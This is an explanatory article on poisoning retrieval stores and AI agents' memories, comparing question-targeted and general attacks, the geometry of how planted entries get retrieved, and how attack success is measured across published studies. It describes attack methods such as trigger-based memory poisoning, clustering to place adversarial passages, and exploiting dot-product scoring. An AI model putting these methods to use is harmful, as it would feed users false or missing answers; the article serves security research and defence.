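# Poisoning retrieval memories: degrading answers in general versus corrupting the answer to one anticipated question

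## Retrieval memories and the two goals of an attacker

A retrieval memory is a store of text that a software system searches before a language model answers a question. The system passes the text it finds to the model, which then writes its answer. The store may contain documents, such as encyclopedia articles or a company's internal files. It may also hold the saved interactions of an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks over many sessions and keeps notes between them. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Developers use it because a model's own knowledge ends at the date of its training data, and because answers based on retrieved text tend to contain fewer made-up claims.

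Anyone who can add text to the store can change answers without touching the model. Security researchers call this poisoning, and an attacker may have either of two goals. In content-based poisoning, the attacker tries to lower the quality of answers across many questions without singling any out. In question-targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to change the answer to a specific question they expect someone to ask. The two can look identical from the outside because both only add text to a database. They differ in what the attacker has to know beforehand, and a measurement designed for one can miss most of the other's effects.

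### How an entry reaches the model

Suppose a town council runs an assistant on its website, and a resident asks what time the Elm Street library closes on Saturday. The council's store holds a few thousand pages and notices, one of which gives the correct time, 5 pm.

Before anyone asks anything, a neural network (the encoder) converts every entry into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. When the question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and compares it with every entry. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the comparison as

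$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i)\big)$$

where $Q$ is the question, $T_i$ is the $i$-th entry, and $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and entries (some retrievers use one encoder for both). Sim is a measure of closeness, for instance the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The retriever ranks the store by this score and passes the $k$ highest entries, the top-k, to the model, together with the question and a standing instruction from the developer. With $k = 5$ the model might receive the page of library hours, a notice about holiday closures, the hours of another branch, an events listing and a page about parking. It sees nothing else from the store.

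This score measures how closely an entry resembles the question, not whether it is true, so a page with last year's closing time will rank about as high as the page that replaced it. There are only five slots, so an entry that gets into the top five pushes another one out. An attacker can therefore plant an entry that supplies a false answer or one that just displaces the entry with the right answer.

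Some systems add a reranking step after retrieval. Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-POISONRAG*, study a pipeline for captioned images in which the retriever proposes candidates and a second model, the reranker, keeps the most relevant. In such a system, only the candidates kept by the reranker reach the model that answers, so they are the top-k that matters.

An agent's memory has an earlier stage too, because the agent itself usually decides what to write down. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe such a memory as a store, a function that writes to it and a function that retrieves from it. They identify four occasions for writing:

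- an explicit instruction tells the agent to remember something;
- a standing policy tells it to save whatever seems useful;
- the conversation grows too long or ends, and the agent condenses it;
- the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

The agent stores what the instruction dictates on the first occasion, but the model's judgement shapes the stored text on the other three. For example, a resident's personal assistant might read a web page about the library in March, save a one-line note, and use that note to answer a question in June.

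The note need not repeat the page word for word, which *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) treats as a separate hurdle. The attacker's information has to survive summarising and filtering, be retrieved for a later question, and then affect the answer. Storage can also help the attacker. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a poisoned entry may gain retrieval priority and apparent authority when the system distils it into a general lesson.

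### Reach and failure are separate choices

Each of the two goals involves two decisions that papers often treat as one. The attacker chooses which questions the poison should affect and what kind of failure it should cause.

An attack on the council's assistant is narrowest when it targets only the Saturday question, or a fixed list of such questions. Topic-level poisoning is somewhat wider. The attacker knows that residents will ask about the library, but not what they will ask or how they will word it. The attacker can also use a trigger, a word or phrase that makes the retriever return the poisoned entry whenever it appears in a question. If the trigger were the library's name, the poison would affect every question that mentions Elm Street but no others. The widest attack targets everything anyone asks the assistant, including questions about rubbish collection and parking permits.

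These boundaries are less clear in practice. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Confundo* that users often do not ask the exact question the attacker prepared for, so even an attack on one question needs to work for some rewordings of it, though this range is still much narrower than a topic.

The attacker may want the failure to be a chosen false answer (1 pm), any answer other than 5 pm, or a refusal such as "I don't know". Poisoning that aims for a refusal is a refusal attack, which much of the literature calls denial of service.

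Most published attacks that aim for a chosen answer target questions the attacker knows in advance. PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues) plants several texts for each question. CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), and the attack in *ToxicRAG* (2026) each use only one text per question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks with wider reach. GASLITE makes the attacker's content rank highly for unseen questions about a concept, and Topic-FlipRAG steers the stance an answer takes. AgentPoison plants records in an agent's memory that a trigger later causes the agent to retrieve. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested three "jamming" attacks, which provoke refusals, and also ran three trigger attacks,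 AgentPoison, BadRAG and Phantom, with refusal as the aim.

| Reach | A chosen false answer or action | Any wrong answer | A refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known question, or a fixed list | PoisonedRAG; CorruptRAG; ToxicRAG; localized attack of Ha and colleagues | Hallucination attack of Hu and colleagues (closest fit) | Jamming attacks |
| A topic | GASLITE; Topic-FlipRAG (opinions) | – | – |
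| Any question with a trigger | AgentPoison | – | BadRAG, Phantom and AgentPoison, as Zhang and colleagues ran them |
| All questions | – | Globalized attack of Ha and colleagues; corpus poisoning (secures retrieval only) | Globalized attack in its "sorry" version |

A dash means only that none of the attacks named above belongs in the cell. The bottom-left cell is nearly empty by definition, though, because an answer like "1 pm" doesn't answer a question about parking permits. Only a stock reply could serve as the chosen answer to every question.

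Zhang and colleagues present three "escalating" types of attack: targeted poisoning, denial of service, and denial of service with a trigger. In their formal definition of the second type, the attacker selects a set of questions in advance and plants texts for each one. This is much narrower than their prose description, which says the attack makes the system refuse general user queries. They also list the question as known to the attacker in all three jamming attacks. A refusal attack of this kind could hide the library's Saturday hours and leave every other answer intact. This makes it question-targeted poisoning rather than general disruption, even though the output is a refusal.

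By contrast, the globalized attack of Ha and colleagues clearly targets every question in the task, but the type of failure it causes is harder to classify. The attacker plants a single image meant to rank highly for all of them. In one version, the attacker has access to the internal parameters of the retriever, the reranker and the answering model (white-box access), and tunes the image so that the model replies "sorry" whatever the question. Ha and colleagues call this an irrelevant answer, but a user would probably read it as a refusal, so the table lists it as one.

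Corpus poisoning is an incomplete attack by comparison. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) describes it as getting documents retrieved without guaranteeing that they lead to harmful output. Zou and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work by Zhong and colleagues, whose strings of random characters were retrieved for questions indiscriminately but could not make a model give a particular answer. Once an entry is in the top-k, its effect depends on what it contains.

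*MemVenom* (2026), which concerns web agents with memories of text and images, shows why a trigger deserves its own row. Its poisoned memories were retrieved when the trigger was present and rarely otherwise, whereas those from an adapted form of corpus poisoning were also retrieved on clean inputs. An operator who spot-checks an assistant with ordinary questions has some chance of noticing poison that is retrieved for any input, but poison that is retrieved only in response to a particular phrase can go unnoticed for months.

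### One distinction under several names

Ha and colleagues divide attacks into localized and globalized, which they equate with targeted and untargeted. Xu and colleagues distinguish fixed-query attacks from trigger-based and generalized ones. Their survey is also the clearest in separating which questions an attack affects from how the answers fail. They label each attack by the property it violates (integrity for attacker-chosen content, availability for refusals and failures to answer) and by whether the attacker knows the questions beforehand. The second label has only two values for poisoning, so topic-based, trigger-based and universal attacks all share one.

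The labels "generalized" and "targeted" can also describe an experiment rather than a method. Xu and colleagues class a technique called AGGD as generalized because it searches for a passage that retrievers return for unseen questions in many domains. Zhang and colleagues run AGGD as a targeted attack, with the question known and the answer chosen. Both descriptions can be correct, but a success rate for AGGD means little without knowing which set-up produced it.

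"Content poisoning" is the most ambiguous of these phrases because it can suggest how the entry got in. A reader might take it to mean that the attacker wrote directly to an agent's memory rather than luring the agent into writing the entry. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) has a clearer term for this, "poisoning via direct access", and puts both AgentPoison and PoisonedRAG under it. But "direct" is ambiguous too. For Dash and colleagues, a direct write is one where an explicit instruction fixes what the agent stores, and their attacker has no access to the memory. The route in is a third choice, independent of reach and failure, since an attacker can edit a database by hand to change one answer or to spoil thousands.

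### What the measures count

Attack success rate is the share of attacked questions that receive the output the attacker chose. In a refusal attack, that output is a refusal, so the rate can measure quite different events in different attacks.

Papers differ in what they count as a match. *ToxicRAG* compares meaning, so "one o'clock" would match "1 pm". Ha and colleagues require an exact match on one dataset and use the overlap of key entities on another, while Zhang and colleagues use a language model as the grader. A strict rule will count some successful attacks as failures.

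Where the counting starts matters more. Lin and colleagues warn that some studies of agent memory measure writing and later use separately, so the activation rate among successfully written entries is not the success rate of the whole attack. If an agent saves half of the planted notes and acts on 80 per cent of those, the attacker has succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts. Dash and colleagues measure success at an earlier stage, formally defining an attack as successful when the target instruction, or a paraphrase of it, enters the store. For this reason, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) replace the usual term in *MemPoison* with "behavioral corruption rate", which counts only final responses that match the attacker's target.

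Exposure is the share of questions for which at least one poisoned entry reaches the top-k. It measures the retriever's part in the attack, not what the model does afterwards. Other papers report similar figures. *MemoryGraft* (2025) reports the proportion of retrieved records that are poisoned. If each of 100 questions retrieves ten records, one of them poisoned, exposure is 100 per cent and *MemoryGraft*'s figure is 10 per cent. Ha and colleagues report the share of planted entries that the system retrieves, which equals exposure when the attacker plants one entry per question but can differ from it when the attacker plants five.

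Accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly. From it comes the measure that Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, proposes in place of attack success rate:

$$\text{utility retained} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without the attack}}$$

Dividing by the original accuracy corrects for how good the system was before the attack. It also hides that starting level, because a fall from 90 to 45 per cent and a fall from 10 to 5 per cent both leave half the utility. Both accuracies should therefore be reported with the ratio.

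### A case of 100 questions

Suppose an evaluator asks the council's assistant the same 100 questions before and after an attack, and the attacker has prepared a false answer to each one. The accuracies, 85 per cent before the attack and 30 per cent after, match a result Karunanidhi measured on an agent's memory. The rest of the breakdown is invented.

| Outcome | Before the attack | After the attack |
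|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 85 | 30 |
| The attacker's answer | 0 | 20 |
| Some other wrong answer | 9 | 15 |
| No answer given | 6 | 35 |

The attack success rate of 20 per cent understates the damage. Utility retained is 30/85, or about 35 per cent, and residents get 55 fewer correct answers than before. Even if each of the attacker's 20 answers replaced a correct one, the attack success rate does not count at least 35 of those 55 losses, nearly two thirds.

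The remaining losses can happen in two ways. The planted entries may take up so much of the top-k that the page with the right hours drops out, and the model answers with another branch's hours. Or the model may receive both 5 pm and 1 pm, have no way to choose between them, and decline to answer. Karunanidhi points out more generally that a system can show low attack success and still be worthless under attack if poison displaces the genuine evidence without installing the attacker's answer. Exposure helps show where the failure occurred. If poison reached the top-k for 90 of the 100 questions, the retriever let nearly all of it through, and the low success rate reflects what the model did with conflicting text.

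Now suppose the attacker cares only about the Saturday question and plants entries for nothing else. The assistant says 1 pm, and the other 99 answers stay as they were. The attack success rate is one out of one. Accuracy falls from 85 to 84 and utility retained is about 99 per cent, which would look like noise on a dashboard because both measures average over all the traffic. For an attacker with one question in mind, attack success rate is the right measure because it covers only the questions that matter to that attacker.

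Success is harder to measure when the attacker only wants to degrade answers in general, because there may be no chosen answer to count. Ha and colleagues define their rate of attacker-chosen answers only for the localized attack. They score the globalized attack by lost accuracy and by how often the system still retrieves the genuine material. The two kinds of score can also diverge within one experiment. *RAG Safety* (2025) poisons knowledge graphs, which are stores of linked facts. Beyond a certain number, planting more false facts mainly pushed the attacker's answers higher in the ranking, while accuracy hardly fell any further because most of the correct answers were already gone.

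The last row of the table, residents who get no answer, should be counted separately from wrong answers. If the two bottom figures after the attack were exchanged, so that 35 residents got some other wrong answer and 15 got none, accuracy would still be 30 per cent and the attack success rate 20 per cent. But the town would be worse off, because a resident who gets no answer can phone the library, while one who gets the wrong hours may arrive to find it closed. Lin and colleagues class a false answer as damage to integrity and a missing one as damage to availability. A defence may replace false answers with missing ones, and that may well be sensible, but the attack success rate does not count the missing answers, so a filter that deleted the whole store would get a perfect score.

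Abstentions are also hard to count because some are correct and some have nothing to do with the attack. LongMemEval, the set of questions about long chat histories that Karunanidhi used, includes some questions that the assistant should decline to answer. If the attacker had wanted refusals, all 35 unanswered questions would count as successes, even though the assistant was already declining to answer 6 questions before the attacker planted anything.

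## Formal analysis: what each goal requires the attacker to know

For a planted entry to make the council's assistant say that the library closes at 1 pm, the retriever has to put the entry in the top-k, and the model has to take its answer from that entry rather than from the genuine page or its own knowledge. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. For the second, they require the model to give the false answer when the planted entry is the only text it receives. They reason that the model will then also tend to give the false answer when it receives other texts alongside the entry, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

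The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, so an entry that only repeated the Saturday question would rank first but contain no answer. A convincing false notice about opening hours might make the model answer falsely but rank sixth. Zou and colleagues therefore treat an entry as two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to carry the false claim. Many systems also cut documents into chunks before storing them, and *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) addresses this complication. If the cut falls between the two parts, neither chunk is sure to meet both conditions.

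An attacker who only wants worse answers needs to know less, because entries that displace the genuine page don't have to make the model give a particular answer.

### The two objectives

Zou and colleagues write the goal of a chosen answer to a known question as a maximisation. In slightly adapted notation:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i,\ \mathrm{Top}_k(Q_i;\ \mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\Big]$$

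The attacker has picked the questions $Q_1,\dots,Q_M$, and $R_i$ is the false answer chosen for $Q_i$. The genuine store is $\mathcal{D}$, the set of planted entries is $\Gamma$, and $\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma$ is the store containing both. $\mathrm{Top}_k$ is the $k$ highest-ranked entries, and $\mathrm{LLM}$ is the model's answer given the question and those entries. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The expression is therefore the attack success rate, and the attacker picks $\Gamma$ to maximize it. For the Saturday question alone, $M=1$.

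An attacker who doesn't know the questions has no list to sum over. The sum becomes an average over a distribution $\pi$, which gives the probability of each question someone might ask:

$$\max_{|\Gamma|\le B}\ \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\pi}\Big[V\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(q,\ \mathrm{Top}_k(q;\ \mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $q\sim\pi$ is a question drawn from that distribution, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws, and $B$ is the number of entries the attacker can plant. $V$ is 1 if the reply fails in the way the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues define a special case in which every question contains a trigger and $V$ is 1 for refusals. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages over a large, fixed set of questions on diverse subjects, and its $V$ is 1 when the reply serves one purpose common to all of them, such as refusing to answer or linking to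 the attacker's website.

Replacing $R_i$ with $V$ matters in practice because an attacker who can't foresee a question can't write a false answer to it. Not knowing the question therefore makes both the retrieval condition and the generation condition harder to meet, at least for an attacker who wants a specific falsehood.

The attacker doesn't have $\pi$ either, only a sample from it, but even the "untargeted" attacker in the literature knows quite a lot about what people ask. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) distinguishes three levels of knowledge: the attacker knows all the targeted questions, knows what kind of questions they are, or knows "(almost) nothing" about them. At the second level, the attacker has a sample of questions on the subject, and the paper reports that artificially generated questions can replace real ones. Even at the third level, the attacker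 gets 25,000 real search questions from the same source as the test questions. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, likewise assume a training set of questions and hope that the results carry over to unseen ones.

### One known question and many unknown ones

A planted entry reaches the top-$k$ if it scores higher than the entry that would otherwise have come $k$-th. For a single known question, this threshold is usually low because people write genuine documents to inform readers, not to resemble one particular question, so even good answers leave room for a planted entry to score higher. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) report a top-ten threshold of about 0.68 cosine similarity with BGE-large, a widely used encoder. The vectors they placed around a target question had a cosine similarity of about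 0.98 with it.

That margin leaves room for rewording. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* averages its objective over several variants of one question, which amounts to a very narrow $\pi$. The number of poisoned entries needed also stays small as the store grows. Pathak and Sharma point out that about $k$ entries are enough to fill every slot for one question, because only entries near that question compete with them.

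Many questions are harder because an entry has only one vector, and it has to lie near all of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif work out where it should go. They start from exposure, but the attacker can't see the store and so doesn't know the bars, and a count of successes is awkward to optimise because it changes in jumps. They therefore replace the count with the total similarity between the entry and the sampled questions. With $q_i$ now standing for the vector of the $i$-th question and $p$ for the vector of the entry,

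$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\cdot p \;=\; n\,\bar q\cdot p, \qquad \bar q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i$$

For a $p$ of fixed length, the right-hand side is largest when $p$ points in the direction of $\bar q$, so the best single entry by this measure lies along the average of the targeted question vectors. Zhong and colleagues had already maximised the same average similarity, and Ben-Tov and Sharif show that the task reduces to matching one target vector, however many questions went into it.

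Average similarity is an approximation, because an entry can have a high average without being similar enough to many of the questions to be retrieved for them. Ben-Tov and Sharif say that the average direction is not guaranteed to be the best one for the attack. When they attacked single topics with one entry, however, average similarity and how often the entry was retrieved rose closely together.

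### How far one entry can stretch

A simplified calculation, which comes from none of these papers, shows how much an attacker who targets many questions with one entry depends on those questions being alike. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the $n$ questions are unrelated, so their vectors are at right angles to one another. The sum of the question vectors has length $\sqrt n$, and an entry in that direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt n$ with each question. An entry in any other direction has a lower cosine with at least one question.

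Suppose an entry needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a question to be retrieved for it, and that unrelated questions have perpendicular vectors. An entry placed equally close to two such questions has a similarity of 0.707 with each, so it is retrieved for both. With three questions, the similarity falls to 0.577 and the entry is retrieved for none. No other position would reach all three, because the squared cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, and three cosines of 0.6 would give 1.08. One entry can therefore be retrieved for at most two unrelated questions, and an attacker would need at least 50 entries to reach 100 of them.

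Averaging can fail when the target questions are unrelated. With four such questions, the average direction has a cosine of 0.5 with each, which is below the retrieval threshold for all four. If the attacker averaged only two of them, the poisoned memory would be retrieved for those two.

Now let the questions have something in common, so that every pair has cosine $r$. The squared length of their sum is $n+n(n-1)r$, and the cosine between the average direction and each question becomes

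$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}$$

As $n$ grows, this tends to $\sqrt r$ instead of zero.

| Number of questions | Unrelated ($r=0$) | Loosely related ($r=0.2$) | Same topic ($r=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.775 | 0.866 |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.683 | 0.816 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.529 | 0.742 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.456 | 0.711 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.447 | 0.707 |

At $r=0.5$ the cosine never falls below 0.707. A single entry could then outrank genuine evidence that has a cosine of 0.6 on every question about the Elm Street library, including questions the attacker didn't anticipate, provided the questions are all equally close together. Topic-level poisoning is therefore much nearer to the single-question case than to the general one.

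Real encoders tend to place unrelated questions less than 90 degrees apart. Pathak and Sharma measured the average cosine between pairs of questions for five encoders and found values from 0.061 (MiniLM-L6) to 0.740 (E5-large). For BGE-large it was 0.416, so the formula gives a limit of 0.645 as the number of questions grows, just below their threshold of 0.68. At those values, one entry could serve about a dozen assorted questions but not an unlimited number. This estimate is rough because the threshold differs from question to question and real questions are clustered rather than evenly spaced.

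An encoder that gives all texts similar vectors raises the genuine entries' scores too, and so raises the score a poisoned entry must beat. The value of 0.86 for $\sqrt{0.740}$ on E5-large therefore does not mean that one entry could capture every query. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests with a smaller E5 model, arbitrary toxic statements had an average cosine of 0.685 with unrelated search questions and still never reached the top ten. With MiniLM the corresponding cosine was 0.016. They did find that encoders that give texts more similar vectors tended to be easier to attack, but they present this as a correlation and leave the cause open.

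### Placing several entries

An attacker with a budget of $B$ entries wants to cover as many questions as possible, where an entry covers a question if it meets that question's threshold. This is a form of set cover, a standard problem in computer science with no known method that is both fast and always optimal.

Ben-Tov and Sharif offer a proof that optimal placement is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. The proof has a gap, because it sets every similarity threshold at a cosine of 1 and uses one entry to cover several questions, but a vector of length 1 can only have a cosine of 1 with an identical question vector. The comparison with set cover still explains why attackers rely on rules of thumb, whether or not the theorem holds as stated.

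The attacker usually groups similar sampled questions and aims one entry at the average of each group. Zhong and colleagues did this with k-means, a common grouping method, and *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) still does. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared k-means with several alternatives and found it the best overall, though a greedy version of set cover did slightly better for some encoders when the budget was small. Geng and colleagues object that k-means can produce groups of very unequal size, leaving one entry to serve too many questions, so they use groups of similar size.

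For general disruption, one entry per group may be enough for exposure, but pushing out all the genuine evidence takes about $k$ entries per group. In the example of 100 unrelated questions, with $k=5$, that comes to at least 250 entries, compared with five for the Saturday question.

### Scoring by dot product

This analysis assumes that the retriever compares only the directions of vectors, as cosine similarity does. Some retrievers use the plain dot product, which multiplies the cosine by the lengths of both vectors. The question's vector is the same for every entry, so its length doesn't affect the ranking, but the length of each entry's vector does.

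In the earlier example of 100 unrelated questions, with genuine entries of length 1 and a bar of 0.6, the average direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with each question. A planted entry of length 1 in that direction therefore falls below the bar for every question, but one longer than 6 exceeds it for all 100. With no limit on length, a single entry could exceed the bar for every question with which it has a positive cosine, so the limit of two unrelated questions no longer applies.

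Attackers can't set a vector's length directly, because they write text and the encoder converts it into a vector. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that their crafted passages had unusually long vectors under dot-product retrievers, and that the attack worked better on models that produced longer vectors. They could not say why Contriever, one of these retrievers, allows very long vectors while another seems to limit them. Zhang and colleagues also found dot-product retrieval particularly vulnerable.

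Zou and colleagues use Contriever with dot-product scoring by default in their experiments, and Zhong and colleagues got their highest success rates against it. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider it unrepresentative of other retrievers. Showing that a single entry can capture most questions on Contriever is therefore weak evidence that one could do so on a system that scores by cosine.

### What each attack assumes

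Zhang and colleagues compare thirteen attacks by what the attacker knows about the questions, the retriever, the model and the store. The first four rows below follow their comparison, and the last three follow the papers that introduced the attacks. "Prompt injection" here means planting an instruction to the model instead of a false claim, and "internals" means the component's parameters.

| Attack | Questions | Retriever | Model | Stored corpus |
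|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG and prompt injection (black-box versions), CorruptRAG, jamming attacks | Known | Not needed | Internals not needed | Not needed |
| PoisonedRAG and prompt injection (white-box versions), AGGD | Known | Internals | Internals not needed | Not needed |
| BadRAG, Phantom | Trigger only | Internals | Internals not needed | Not needed |
| AgentPoison | Trigger only | Internals | Internals not needed | Contents known |
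| GASLITE | Sample on one topic (main setting) | Internals | Not needed for retrieval | Not needed |
| Corpus poisoning (Zhong and colleagues) | Large general sample | Internals | Not needed for retrieval | A few passages help |
| UniC-RAG | Large diverse set, or a substitute for it | Internals | Optional | Not needed |

The attacks in the trigger rows are more demanding than they look, because someone still has to type the trigger, even though Zhang and colleagues mark the questions as unknown to the attacker. Users will type a company's name unprompted, but ordinary users have no reason to type an odd phrase that the attacker has tuned to suit the retriever.

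The last column is nearly empty because attackers aim to exceed the threshold by a wide margin, so they don't need to know its exact value.

### Trading one kind of knowledge for another

Every attack in the table requires some knowledge of the questions, the retriever, or both. An attacker who knows the exact question doesn't need the retriever's internals, but all the other attacks in the table use them.

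An attacker who knows the wording of a question has a text that any reasonable retriever will match to it. Zou and colleagues rely on this in their black-box version, which uses the question's own text to get the poisoned passage retrieved. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, confirm that this works across keyword-based and neural retrievers, and find that a few of the question's words are sometimes enough. The attacker therefore doesn't have to know which retriever the council bought or whether the council will replace it.

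No such ready-made text exists for the average of a thousand questions. The average is a point in the encoder's vector space, and the attacker has to test candidates on the encoder to find words that land near it. The resulting passages are specific to that encoder. When Zhong and colleagues moved their passages from one retriever to a closely related one, the success rate was below 0.5 per cent, and between different families it was zero. A version of the attack built for BM25, a standard method that matches shared words, also failed completely. Assorted questions have few words in common beyond ones like "what", which carry almost no weight in the ranking.

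Ben-Tov and Sharif found that stringing the sampled questions together, the obvious way to attack without the encoder, did poorly on most retrievers even when all the questions concerned one topic.

An attacker can know the retriever without having its parameters. *TROPT* (2026) describes a topic-level attack in which the attacker only sends texts to a commercial encoder through its public interface and reads the returned vectors. Using a closed encoder therefore does not protect an operator if anyone can buy access to it. The attacker still has to find out which encoder the operator uses, a step that an attacker who knows the exact question can skip.

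### Whether the model adopts the text

The geometry determines which entries reach the model, but not what the model does with them. Sung and colleagues stop at retrieval for this reason, and Ben-Tov and Sharif's objective has no term for the answer. Zou and colleagues' objective has one, but their attacker can't query the system's own model, so the attacker tests the false text on another available model, which may respond differently.

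The gap remains even when retrieval succeeds completely. Pathak and Sharma filled all ten slots with fluent text carrying the same made-up claim, yet the model repeated it for only 88 per cent of the target questions, although no genuine passage was left to contradict it. The claim was also an arbitrary code, which did not conflict with anything in the model's training. It is harder to make a model repeat a false closing time that competes with the genuine page, or a false fact that contradicts its training, and the result depends on how the particular model handles conflicting text.

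## Retrieval experiments: how much of the question the attacker must know

Early attacks on neural search edited a passage to change its rank for one question or a small set of questions. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues ran the first test of whether planted passages would be retrieved for questions the attacker had never seen. They tested only the retriever, so their results don't show how the passages affected answers.

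### Planting entries for unseen questions

The attacker in this test had the parameters of five retrievers. Zhong and colleagues tuned passages on 132,803 training questions from Natural Questions, whose store holds 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. They then measured exposure, the share of questions for which a planted passage was among the top 20 results, on 3,452 other questions. With one planted passage, exposure was 84.2 per cent for the retriever Contriever and at most 1 per cent for each of the other four. With 50 passages, exposure for those four was between 18.8 and 80.9 per cent. With 500 passages, less than 0.02 per cent of the store, exposure was at least 50 per cent for all five.

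The passages also worked in collections they were not written for. Fifty passages tuned on Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1 per cent of questions in a finance collection and 69.6 per cent in a collection of debate arguments. These figures are for Contriever, though, and most of the passages were meaningless jumbles of words. Passages that carried a message were retrieved less often. When Zhong and colleagues made each passage open with a fixed sentence of misinformation, exposure on Natural Questions fell from 84.2 to 11.7 per cent with one passage and from 98.1 to 59.6 per cent with ten.

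Contriever's dot-product scoring explains much of the rest. Zhong and colleagues also equalised the lengths of all passage vectors, which makes the ranking the same as ranking by cosine similarity. Exposure from 50 passages dropped from 99.4 per cent to zero. They did not tune new passages for the changed retriever, so the result shows that those passages depended on the length of their vectors, not that cosine scoring defeats every such attack.

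Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code and mostly confirmed the findings, with one large discrepancy. For a version of Contriever further trained on search questions, they measured 48.4 per cent exposure from a single passage, while the original paper gives 0.5 per cent. They suspect a typing error but got no reply when they asked about it.

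They also tested an attacker with no sample of questions. This attacker groups the passages already in the store and aims one planted entry at the average of each group, so it needs to know the store's contents but not the questions. Planting 0.01 per cent of the store, about six entries in the finance collection and one in the debate collection, gave over 80 per cent exposure on both versions of Contriever. It had very little effect on three other retrievers, which also score by dot product. The difference seems to depend on how long the attacker can make the planted entries' vectors. In the debate collection, planted entries for Contriever had vectors about five times as long as genuine ones, while those for Dragon+, one of the resistant retrievers, were only 8 per cent longer.

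### Knowing the question, the topic or almost nothing

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared nine retrievers at all three levels of knowledge. Their attacker has white-box access to the retriever but cannot alter it or read the store. Every planted entry opens with a message the attacker wants to spread and continues with text tuned to raise its rank. The store is MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search questions, and $k$ is 10.

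The attacker who knew the exact question targeted 50 questions separately, with one entry for each. The attacker who knew only the topic targeted eight topics, including Harry Potter, vaccines, mortgages and Boston. For each topic, this attacker received half of the questions and could insert up to ten entries, which were tested on the other half. The attacker who knew almost nothing received the general sample of 25,000 questions and could insert up to 100 entries, which were tested on about 7,000 other questions.

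| Retriever | Scoring | Known question, 1 entry | Topic, 1 entry | Topic, 10 entries | General, 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 100% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 100% | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 100% | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 100% | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
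| E5 | Cosine | 100% | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 100% | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 100% | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 100% | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

The figures are exposure, averaged over the 50 questions in the third column and over the eight topics in the next two.

When the attacker knew the question, the planted entry ranked first every time on all nine retrievers, but this required the retriever's parameters. An attacker who only added the question's wording to the message got the entry into the top ten for between 31 per cent (ANCE) and 96 per cent (Contriever) of questions, depending on the retriever. These figures probably understate what an attacker without the parameters could do, because the messages were toxic statements unrelated to the questions, which made the entries less similar to the questions. A false notice about library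 hours would already be much closer to a question about library hours.

Excluding the two versions of Contriever, average exposure for a topic was 26 per cent with one entry and 54 per cent with ten. For general questions, it was 7 per cent with 100 entries. Ten times as many entries produced about a seventh of the exposure, roughly as expected from the geometry.

Near-duplicates between the attacker's half of the questions and the test half could have inflated the topic results. Ben-Tov and Sharif checked this on two topics by keeping only the 30 per cent of test questions least similar to any of the attacker's. Exposure fell from 64 to 57 per cent for the iPhone and from 72 to 59 per cent for mortgages, so near-duplicates help the attacker but do not account for most of the effect.

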